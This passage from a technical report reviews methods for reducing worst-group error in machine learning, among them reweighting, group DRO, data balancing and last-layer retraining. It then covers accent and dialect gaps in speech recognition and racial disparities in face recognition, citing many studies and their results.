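Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, reached the same conclusion for the squared loss with a different proof. In a linear model, each training step moves the parameters by a mixture of the training inputs, and the weights change only the proportions of that mixture. When there are more parameters than examples, and no input is a mixture of the others, only one setting of the parameters that such steps can reach fits every example exactly, so every weighting that fits the data perfectly ends there. Zhai and colleagues extended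 the proof to extremely wide neural networks and to weights that change during training, including those in group DRO, provided that each weight settles at a value above zero.

### Stopping early, penalising large parameters, or changing the loss

Stopping training early keeps the margins small enough for log w to matter. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters, which similarly keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the penalty restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, presumably because it doesn't penalize large parameters.

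The weight alone no longer determines the size of the correction. In the two-example case, a weight of 256 moves the boundary almost twice as far at time 10 as at time 1,000. Even if someone chooses weights to match known population shares, as a statistician would, the correction also depends on the stopping time or the penalty. Byrd and Lipton asked whether there was a principled way to set either, but had no answer. Zhai and colleagues add that a small penalty has almost no effect, and that it must be large enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

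Another option is a loss that falls more slowly than the exponential. If an example's loss is 1/margin² once its margin is large, a weight of 16 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 4, and that factor stays the same as the margins grow. In the two-example case with a weight of 256, the boundary then settles permanently at −0.6. Zhai and colleagues list losses of this type among the possible remedies, along with methods that demand larger margins for small groups.

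### Birds, backgrounds and group DRO

A model that fits every training example often still does worse on new examples from some groups than from others. A common reason is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps predict the label in most of the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct. For instance, networks trained to detect pneumonia have relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays.

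To study the problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds appear in forests. A network that used only the background would classify 95 percent of the training images correctly but get every waterbird in a forest wrong. Of the 4,795 training images, 184 show landbirds over water and only 56 show waterbirds in forests.

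The second task was to predict whether a person's hair is blond, using celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can do well on average by treating maleness as evidence against blond hair.

Group DRO is meant to protect such groups by minimising the worst group's loss. It gives each group a weight, which it repeatedly multiplies during training by a number that increases with the group's current loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. The groups with the most errors therefore get the most influence on the next steps. But a network that has fitted all its training data has a training loss near zero in every group, so Group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce.

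Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard image network, in three ways and measured its accuracy on new images from the group it classified least accurately.

| Regime | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
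| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO did not help. It did help on Waterbirds. The argument about zero loss does not predict this improvement, but that argument describes a limit that real training only approaches. With a strong penalty or early stopping, group DRO worked well on both tasks.

The same regularisation made ordinary training worse for the small groups. The network could no longer fit every example, so it learned the common ones and got more of the rare ones wrong. A developer who adds regularisation to help minorities, but does not also use group DRO or weights, may therefore harm them.

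Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with fixed weights that count every group equally, tuning the penalty and stopping time for each method. On Waterbirds, fixed weights reached 88.0 percent accuracy on the worst group, close to group DRO's 91.4. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" make a contradiction more likely, they reached 64.8 percent, below ordinary training's 66.4 and group DRO's 77.7.

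### Why a larger network can serve the small group worse

A follow-up paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), kept the weights fixed and varied the size of the model. The smallest CelebA network had an error rate of 25.6 percent on its worst group. As the network became wider, its average error fell, but its worst-group error rose above 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4 percent.

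Their explanation is based on how many images the model has to memorise, meaning fit using accidental details that don't help with new images. A Waterbirds model that relies on the background must memorise the 240 images in which the bird and background don't match, while one that relies on the bird must memorise every image in which the bird is hard to identify. If that were one image in ten, there would be about 480. Memorising takes large parameters, and the max-margin solution fits every training image with the smallest parameters possible, so training produces a model that relies on the background.

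If this account is right, increasing the model's size should stop making errors worse when the groups are balanced or the background is less informative. Both predictions held in simulations with 3,000 artificial examples. The account also fits Hooker's objection to blaming data alone, since here the same data and weights produce very different errors depending on the model's size.

### Throwing data away

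Unlike weighting examples, deleting them can change which ones are nearest to the boundary, and therefore where the boundary is. It also makes the network less likely to memorise the exceptions, since they make up half the images in a balanced set.

Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to 1,387 images, the size of the smallest group, which left 3.4 percent of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best weighted model, which was trained on all the data. Average error was about 11 percent for both.

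*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, a theoretical paper from 2022, proves that such balancing helps a max-margin classifier when extreme values are common in the data. A large group then includes more extreme examples than a small one, and these shift the boundary, which depends on the examples nearest to it.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader comparison on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

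| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Drop with only weak regularisation | Drop when choosing the model without group labels | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 9.4 points | 15.6 points | 39 |
| Equal weights for groups | 78.4% | 12.0 points | 17.2 points | 33 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 10.3 points | 14.9 points | 39 |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | 78.8% | 1.5 points | 10.4 points | 5 |

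Discarding majority examples nearly matched group DRO, was much faster, and hardly depended on regularisation. Weighting with early stopping may succeed partly because it also leaves out majority examples. Idrissi and colleagues applied weights by drawing rare examples more often, and training for their best weighted CelebA model stopped so early that it had used only about 44 percent of the majority's images.

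MultiNLI was again the exception, with 68.9 percent for discarding data and 78.0 percent for group DRO. Negation words appear in only a small share of its sentences, so balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a weak correlation. Idrissi and colleagues also wondered whether the other benchmarks were too easy, which seems a fair worry since so little data was enough to do well on them. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) recommend balanced subsets partly as a remedy for bias, but their demonstration uses coloured digits, and they warn that aggressive pruning may amplify bias.

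### Retraining only the last layer

The early layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds the results to reach an answer. A network that misclassifies gulls in forests might have no features for telling birds apart, or it might have them but give too much importance to the background.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4 percent, but it had learned to recognise the birds. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94 percent, close to the 95.5 percent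 of a network trained only on birds against grey.

The remedy is to train the network in the ordinary way, throw out the last layer, and fit a new one on a small set in which all groups are equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA. The new layer is a logistic regression, so fitting it takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for a dataset of over a million images.

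The balanced set should consist of images the network has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data works less well. This makes sense if the network has memorised the exceptions in that data, because their features then already lead to the right answer for accidental reasons.

The correction lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, with groups weighted as in the training data. Some loss is to be expected, since most gulls are near water and the background therefore helps classify them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions as long as new data resemble the training data.

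The result is less certain to hold beyond these benchmarks. The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, so it did not have to learn to recognise birds from the 4,795 images. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without this earlier training, on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object below. They could usually recover the harder feature, but not reliably when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the object was a car or truck. Last-layer retraining also did little to stop image networks from relying on texture instead of shape. It raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on images without their normal textures produced a share of 81.4 percent.

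Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. The earlier layers still carry the misleading information, and a new last layer can still use some of it.

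### When nobody has recorded the groups

Most of these methods need group labels for at least some examples. A popular way to avoid this requirement is Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with those examples repeated many times. The idea is that a briefly trained network relies on the easy pattern, so its mistakes should be the examples that don't fit it.

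In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1 percent accuracy for the worst group, barely above ordinary training. Simply balancing the labels, so that blond and non-blond people counted equally whatever their sex, reached 76.2 percent. All of these figures depend on group labels in a separate validation set, which the researchers used to choose the penalty, the stopping time and other settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, accuracy for the worst group fell to 54.4 percent with Just Train Twice and 57.9 percent with ordinary training.

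But the labels don't have to be complete or exact. Last-layer retraining uses them only for the small balanced set, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work that replaces even this set with held-out examples weighted by their loss. Group DRO can also work with inaccurate labels. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced each person's sex label with a label for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct labels and 37.8 percent for ordinary training with the same penalty.

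## Speech recognition: how accent and dialect gaps arise and how far retraining closes them

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for the Black speakers and 19 percent for the white speakers, as Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) recount in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*. The systems also misunderstood Black speakers twice as often when both groups said identical phrases, according to Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*.

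Grammar and vocabulary cannot explain that result, because the phrases were identical. Koenecke's team also examined language models, the part of a recogniser that estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Slides from the University of Washington describe the test, which used perplexity, roughly the number of reasonable continuations of a phrase. Perplexity was lower for African American English, a dialect with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, than for general American English. The language models therefore predicted the dialect no worse, which left pronunciation as the explanation. Koenecke named training data as the most likely underlying cause, since most of the standard recordings come from white speakers.

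A smaller study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), links some of the errors to particular vowels. It tested four commercial systems in 2022 and found mean error rates of 20 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. Errors for Black speakers clustered around vowels that they pronounce differently from their white neighbours, such as those in "cot" and "caught". The study had only four speakers in each group, and they read single words inside the frame "write … today", a very different task from an interview, so the narrower gap is not evidence of progress since 2020.

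### From sound to text

A traditional recogniser cuts a recording into short slices and describes each by a list of numbers, mainly how much energy it has at different pitches. An acoustic model estimates how well those numbers fit each speech sound, and a pronunciation dictionary links sequences of sounds to words. The language model, which has trained on text, estimates how likely each sequence of words is before anyone hears the recording. The recogniser then picks the words for which the product of the two estimates is highest:

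P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

Either factor can disadvantage a dialect speaker. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes a rule that lets speakers of African American English leave out "is" or "are" where mainstream English would allow a contraction, as in "They walking too fast". Suppose someone says this and the acoustic model scores "they" at 0.5 and "they're" at 0.1. A language model trained mostly on standard English might give "they walking" a probability of 0.001 and "they're walking" 0.02. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.0005 for "they walking" and 0.002 for "they're walking", so the recogniser writes "they're walking", even though the acoustic score for "they" was five times higher.

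Newer systems merge these parts. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models from three generations. The oldest, wav2vec 2.0, turns sound into letters without a language model. OpenAI's Whisper is a single network that writes the transcript piece by piece, and it learned what usually comes next from the transcripts of 680,000 hours of audio. The newest systems pass a condensed version of the recording to a large language model already trained on written text.

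### Where a gap can enter

A shortage of recordings mainly affects the acoustic model. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work showing that African American English is scarce in the major speech collections, and that grammatical features such as "ain't" and the invariant "be" are rare in several of them. The dialect is also scarce in written text, making up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in open collections for training language models. Common quality filters, which discard pages that look badly written, remove it more often than mainstream American English.

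The training transcripts can also be wrong. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a review of 44 studies, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) warn that annotators who do not know the dialect may mislabel its forms. A model trained on those transcripts learns the mistakes as correct answers.

Users' reactions can make the shortage worse. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors left African American users feeling "othered", and that these users changed how they spoke to get better results. A company that collects training data from its own users would then record less of the dialect than those users speak at home. Hashimoto and colleagues described a more severe version of this feedback loop, in which badly served users leave altogether.

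A developer will not notice any of this if the test recordings have the same skew. *Connecting the Dots* counts 61 evaluations in the technical reports of well-known recognisers, only 12 of which considered accent diversity at all. VoxPopuli, a multilingual collection, does include accented English, but only in 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours. If the error rate on those hours rose by 30 points, the overall average would rise by about half a point.

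Gaps can also widen after training, when engineers shrink a model to make it cheaper to run. Kolluri and colleagues built a recogniser from the sound-processing half of Whisper and a small language model, removed the top two of its 32 sound-processing layers, and retrained the part that connects the two halves. The overall word error rate fell from 21.6 to 21.1 percent, but Black speakers' error rate rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, and they were the only group whose rate rose significantly.

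Some causes lie outside the recogniser's training. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of over 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) mention telephone codecs that degrade women's speech more than men's, and software that cuts people off when they pause mid-sentence. More recordings of accented speech would not correct either problem.

### Fine-tuning on 26 accents

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* tests how far retraining can make up for the shortage of recordings. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on conversations from a 40-hour collection of accented English. They computed the error rate for each of 26 accent groups, the mean across the groups, and the gap between the best and worst groups.

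They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several objectives meant to produce fairer results, including group DRO. The most successful of these on Whisper adds the average loss and the worst group's loss with equal weight, plus two small terms, one to discourage overconfident predictions and one to discourage patterns that hold for only some groups. Each cell in the table gives the mean error rate in percent, then the gap between the best and worst accents in percentage points.

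| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO alone | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 58.3 / 114.0 | 26.7 / 30.1 | 33.3 / 37.6 | 24.1 / 30.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 61.1 / 92.6 | 31.8 / 47.6 | 38.2 / 48.3 | 28.2 / 35.3 |
| Whisper-small | 67.8 / 120.5 | 32.9 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 41.9 | 30.3 / 45.1 |
| Seamless-large | 65.3 / 52.7 | 29.4 / 43.3 | 28.1 / 36.0 | 27.1 / 37.6 |
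| Seamless-medium | 67.2 / 42.5 | 40.5 / 50.8 | 26.8 / 38.2 | 29.0 / 29.0 |

A gap of 114 points is possible because a recogniser that inserts enough extra words can have an error rate above 100 percent.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the new data lowered Whisper-large's mean error by 31.6 points and accounted for all of the narrowing of the gap. The combined objective lowered the mean error by another 2.6 points, for a total of 34.2, but left the gap unchanged. Group DRO alone left a higher mean error and a wider gap than ordinary fine-tuning. The combined objective gave the lowest mean error at all five sizes of Whisper, but it left a narrower gap than ordinary fine-tuning only with Whisper-medium.

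The training objective mattered much more for SeamlessM4T. Ordinary fine-tuning of the medium model lowered the mean error but widened the gap from 42.5 to 50.8 points, because some accents improved much more than others. Group DRO reduced the gap to 38.2 points and the mean error to 26.8 percent, compared with 40.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. It isn't clear why the two model families behave so differently, so a developer would have to try both kinds of training and measure the error for each accent.

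The experiment probably overstates how much the models learned about accents. The training and test recordings come from the same collection, so the models could also have learned its conversational style, recording conditions and transcribers' habits. A comparison run using the same amount of conversation in mainstream accents would show how much of the 31.6 points was due to accent.

The gap between the best- and worst-recognized accents is also a noisy measure. The conversations last between 20 and 60 minutes, so 40 hours can contain at most 120 of them, spread over more than 40 accents. With so few speakers per accent, one unclear speaker can determine which accent comes last. This may partly explain why Romanian and Italian accents differed by nearly 20 points, although the languages are closely related.

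### Equal hours of Irish

Irish is a good language for testing LeCun's proposal to equalise the categories in the training data, because it has no spoken standard, only three main dialects: Ulster, Connacht and Munster. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model on equal amounts of all three. With 143.5 hours of recordings in total, the word error rate was 26.3 percent for Ulster speakers, 23.7 percent for Connacht and 20.0 percent for Munster.

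The researchers then added and removed one dialect's recordings at a time. With 16 hours of each dialect, the error rate for Ulster was 37.4 percent. Another 30 hours of Ulster speech lowered it to 31.0 percent, but Connacht's rate also fell, to 28.6 percent, and Munster's to 25.8. Ulster now had nearly three times as much training data as either of the others and still had the highest error rate. The original 16 hours were read speech, which was what the researchers wanted to recognize, but the extra hours were mostly broadcast conversation. More read speech might have helped more.

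Taking the Connacht recordings out of the large training set raised the error rate for Connacht speakers by only 6.8 points, because recordings of the other dialects largely made up for the loss. Taking out the Ulster recordings raised the error rate for Ulster speakers by 19.8 points. This suggests that Ulster speakers gain less from recordings of the other two dialects, because Ulster Irish sounds the most different of the three, and that equal hours of each dialect therefore leave them with less useful data. Lonergan and colleagues plan to collect more Ulster speech than a balanced collection would include.

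The researchers left out the language model on purpose because existing collections of Irish text do not record which dialect each text is in, and a language model trained on them might favour one dialect without anyone knowing. Leaving it out makes the effect of the recordings easier to see, but it also makes all the error rates higher than in a finished product.

### Gaps in points and gaps as ratios

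Increasing the balanced Irish data from 53.5 to 143.5 hours cut the error rate by about 11 percentage points for both Ulster and Munster speakers. The gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 6.7 points to 6.3. But because both rates fell, the relative gap grew slightly, with the Ulster error rate going from 1.2 times the Munster rate to 1.3 times.

Other comparisons show the same conflict on a larger scale. The first two rows below come from Ginjala and colleagues, and the next two from Kolluri and colleagues.

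| System and groups | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, Black and white speakers | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, Black and white speakers | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Whisper-based recogniser, Black and Asian speakers | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |
| The same with eight layers removed | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.9 |
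| Irish, 53.5 hours, Ulster and Munster | 37.4% | 30.7% | 6.7 points | 1.2 |
| Irish, 143.5 hours, Ulster and Munster | 26.3% | 20.0% | 6.3 points | 1.3 |

The ratio of the two groups' error rates makes wav2vec 2.0 look fairer than Qwen3-ASR, a recent system built on a large language model. But wav2vec 2.0 gets four in ten of Black speakers' words wrong, and anyone dictating a message would rather use Qwen3-ASR. Removing eight layers from the Whisper-based recogniser nearly doubled both groups' error rates and widened the difference between them by 11 percentage points, but the ratio does not show this harm.

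The ratio can also improve because everyone's transcripts get worse. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30 percent of each recording, the ratio between the highest and lowest ethnic-group error rates fell for all nine models. They still use the ratio as their main measure because it doesn't depend on how hard the recordings are, but they recommend that developers also report each group's error rate.

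The difference in percentage points can also be misleading. Suppose a hospital considers dictation safe only when fewer than 5 percent of the words are wrong. Neither Black nor white doctors could use wav2vec 2.0. White doctors could use Qwen3-ASR but Black doctors could not, even though the difference between their error rates is almost two-thirds smaller than with wav2vec 2.0. The error rate of the worst-served group would be more useful to the hospital than either measure of the gap.

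Retraining without regard to speaker groups can lower error rates for everyone while increasing the ratio between groups' error rates. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned their shortened recognisers on general English recordings, with no information about who was speaking. Every group's error rate fell, but the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' error rates rose at every depth they compared.

### Invented words and the design of the recogniser

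Ginjala and colleagues tested whether adding a large language model to a speech recognizer makes racial gaps worse, since such models learn mainly from standard written English. They used Fair-Speech, a set of recordings in which Americans of seven ethnic groups read the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine models. But in the systems built on large language models, the worst group's error rate was 2.3 to 3.7 times the best group's. That ratio was no higher overall than in the Whisper models, where it was 3.1 to 4.0.

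That is only partly reassuring. Everyone read the same sentences, so the recordings contained little or no dialect grammar for the language models to "correct", and the test could not reveal mistakes like "they're walking". The groups also seem to differ in more than accent. Whisper-large-v3 got 9.4 percent of white speakers' words wrong and 3.3 percent of Asian speakers' words, and pronunciation alone seems unlikely to explain this. Different phones or noisier rooms could contribute, and Lin and colleagues list the recording channel among the things that can stand in for a demographic group.

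On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper-medium had an error rate of 13.2 percent, and the larger Whisper-large-v3 had 19.0 percent. The larger model substituted fewer wrong words (8.3 percent, down from 10.0), but it inserted more words that nobody had said (9.6 per hundred spoken, up from 1.5). For American accents, the insertion rate was about one per hundred.

Some of these insertions were harmless short words, and others were phrases repeated in a loop. About 9 percent changed the meaning. One speaker's "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", a fluent sentence that a reader would have no reason to doubt. On the same recordings, none of the five systems built on large language models inserted more than 3.1 words per hundred.

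The error rates were also erratic. Inserting silence equal to 75 percent of the recordings' original length lowered Whisper-large-v3's error rate for Indian accents from 19.2 to 14.5 percent but raised it for English accents from 7.7 to 30.4 percent. A developer who tested only clean audio could easily misjudge which accent needs attention.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that fairness depends mainly on the design of the part that processes sound, especially how strongly it compresses the recording before passing it on. Their figures for accents fit this conclusion. Among three systems of similar size, the ratio between the worst and best groups rose with compression, from 1.8 at low to 2.0 at medium and 3.3 at high. For ethnicity, however, the ratio was lower in the high-compression system than in the low-compression one, at 2.5 against 3.0. The systems also come from different companies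 and were trained on different data, which Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge as a confound. The comparison supports Hooker's view that design choices affect who gets the errors, but it does not establish that compression matters most.

### Whether newer and larger models close the gap

Fine-tuning experiments measure what developers can do when they set out to serve more accents, while *Connecting the Dots* examines the systems they have released. For each of its eight test sets, it compares a standard accent with the minority accent that had the highest average error rate over 16 systems. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank significantly over the four years in only two sets, and in one of them, the British and Irish set, it widened again with the latest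 releases.

Some new models were far worse than older ones at recognizing particular accents. Meta's MMS, a 2023 model meant to cover over a thousand languages, had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than the earlier Whisper model on one set of English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Error rates for standard accents also rose with some releases, but the average increase was much smaller in most of the test sets. Developers routinely test standard accents and would probably notice a serious decline before release.

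The comparison is evidence against the hope that gaps will disappear on their own as the industry builds bigger models. It does not show that more training data fails to help. The 16 systems differ in developer, data and purpose, so release date is a poor stand-in for the amount of accented speech in the training data. With only 16 systems, a correlation between date and gap also has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a modest downward trend.

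Mojarad and Tang made a more controlled comparison, using 10,036 stretches of speech by 223 African American speakers. They looked at two features of the dialect: leaving out "is" or "are", and dropping a final consonant, as when "test" sounds like "tes". They ran the recordings through five recognisers, including two pairs that differ mainly in model size or in the amount of training data.

Utterances missing an "is" or "are" had error rates 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher, or one extra wrong word in every seven to ten. A dropped consonant made the recognisers more likely to get that word wrong, but it raised the whole utterance's error rate by at most about 3 points, and in most of the systems even that increase disappeared under stricter analysis.

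| Pair of recognisers | Overall error rate | Extra errors with a missing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training speech | 56.4% | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 95 million parameters | 47.9% | 11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 317 million parameters | 42.1% | 13.0 points |

The better recogniser in each pair made fewer errors overall but had a larger penalty for the missing verb. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether the increases were statistically significant, so the results support only the conclusion that neither more parameters nor ten times as much general speech reduced the penalty. The comparison covers only two pairs, both of fairly old designs. The study included only the smallest version of Whisper, with 39 million parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

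The result is compatible with Koenecke's, which pointed to pronunciation, because her comparison of identical phrases held grammar constant and could not measure its effect. Pronunciation also covers much more than dropped consonants, including the vowels that Scott and colleagues studied. And Mojarad and Tang may have underestimated the effect of dropped consonants, because random errors in identifying them make a real difference look smaller. They used software to detect dropped consonants, and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time.

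Leaving out the verb "is" may not account for all of the added recognition errors, because people who leave it out may use other features of the dialect in the same sentence, and Mojarad and Tang labelled only two features.

People can also disagree about what counts as an error. The reference transcripts use standard spelling for words with dropped consonants, so when a speaker says "tes", the recogniser must write "test" to be marked correct. But when a speaker leaves out a verb, the transcripts leave it out too, and adding "is" counts as an error. Someone who wants readable minutes of a meeting might prefer the added verb, but a court reporter would not.

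### Six hundred hours of African American English

The largest attempt to supply the missing recordings is Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership between Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. Google announced it in September 2023 in Heldreth's *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, and promised a framework for collecting the data responsibly so that it would benefit Black communities. Researchers travelled around the United States to record regional dialects and collected more than 600 hours of speech, according to Howard University. The dataset came out in June 2025 (Black America Web, 2025).

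The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition* reported that only researchers at historically Black colleges and universities would initially receive the data, while Google's developers would use it to improve the company's existing products. This arrangement partly meets Cunningham and colleagues' request that communities have a say in how others use recordings of their speech. It also delays the benefit for people who use other companies' recognisers.

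Six hundred hours is 15 times the size of the collection that produced such large improvements across 26 accents, and it covers only one family of dialects. But it is tiny compared with the training data for a general recogniser. If OpenAI had simply added it to Whisper's 680,000 hours, it would have made up less than 0.1% of the total, and ordinary training would have done little to adapt the model to those dialects. The recordings are more likely to help if they are used for fine-tuning or given a much larger weight in training.

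Which recordings developers choose may matter too. Mojarad and Tang recommend prioritizing utterances with the features that affect errors most, instead of adding dialect speech indiscriminately. For African American English, that would mean looking for sentences with a missing "is" or "are" before collecting more examples of "tes" for "test".

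## Face recognition: what balanced data corrects and what it leaves

The term "face recognition" covers two tasks: gender classification, which labels the face in a photograph "male" or "female", and face matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Phones, passport gates and police searches use matching, but the most famous evidence of racial bias comes from gender classification, where three companies cut their errors within months. In matching, differences between groups have persisted through years of rapid progress, and balanced training data has removed only part of them.

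### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. It found that in two existing collections of test faces, 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin, so a classifier could fail often on darker skin and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set balanced by gender and skin type.

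The three systems had error rates of at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men, compared with 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. MIT News reported that two of them were wrong for nearly 47 percent of the women with the darkest skin, which is little better than chance.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit.

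| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Those companies' systems had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for darker-skinned women, so the improvement had occurred at the companies the first audit named, not throughout the industry.

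Microsoft said it had both broadened its training data and improved the classifier, so an outside audit cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Still, leaving aside whether software should assign gender labels at all, gender classification is well suited to correction with better data. The classifier chooses between two answers, and every added photograph of a darker-skinned woman is a direct example of what it used to get wrong. Face matching is harder because the system must tell apart people who were never in its training data.

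### How a matcher compares two faces

Face recognition software finds the face in each photograph, crops it to a standard position and passes it to a neural network. The network turns the face into a list of numbers called a vector, often 512 numbers long. It learns this from photographs of thousands of people. In ArcFace, a widely used training method, each of those people has a central vector, or centre. Training moves the vector of every photograph towards the right person's centre and away from everyone else's. Developers then discard the centres and keep the network, which should now produce similar vectors for any two photographs of the same person, even someone who wasn't in the training photographs.

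A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of vector a. Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of 512, and a passport photograph produced (0.6, 0.8). If a new photograph of the owner produced (0.8, 0.6), the similarity would be 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. If a stranger's photograph produced (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity would be −0.36 + 0.64, or 0.28.

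The software declares a match if the similarity between two photographs reaches a threshold. In *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk about the tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Patrick Grother notes that the system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy. A false match pairs two different people, and a false non-match fails to connect two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

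### One threshold, different false match rates

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that end in a match. System owners usually want this rate to be tiny, so it depends on the rare pairs of strangers whose faces the network scores as most similar. A small difference between groups in typical similarity can therefore produce a large difference in false matches.

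Suppose the similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, but the average is 0 in group A and 0.05 in group B. With a threshold of 0.4, the false match rate is about 1 in 32,000 for group A and 1 in 4,300 for group B, more than seven times as high. With a looser threshold of 0.2, the rates are about 1 in 44 and 1 in 15, a ratio of about three, so the same difference in averages produces a larger ratio when the threshold is stricter.

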